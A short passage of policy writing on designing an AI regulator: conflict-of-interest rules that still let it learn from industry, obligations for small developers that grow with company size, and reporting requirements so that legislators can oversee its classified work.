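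Conflict-of-interest rules must leave the regulator able to learn from industry. Birhane and colleagues draw on campaigns against tobacco companies to recommend separating public from private interests and setting binding rules for officials' contacts with industry. A health ministry can write tobacco rules without much help from cigarette makers, but an AI regulator needs developers' data and some of their former engineers. Wei and colleagues therefore put more weight on building expertise in government and finding independent funding for outside researchers. Waiting periods between government and industry jobs and published records of meetings would also help.

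Exemptions for small AI developers could discourage them from growing, as the French rules do. Regulators could avoid this by increasing duties gradually as a company grows, starting with incident reports and adding audits later.

Legislative oversight works only if legislators know what an agency is doing. In the 1970s Congress investigated abuses by American intelligence agencies, then set up permanent committees and a special court to supervise them. That court later secretly approved the bulk collection of phone records, and most of the public didn't learn of it for seven years. If an AI regulator relies on classified tests, Congress could require it to report every model blocked, every exemption granted and every new use of surveillance powers to congressional committees, with a public version due by a fixed date.
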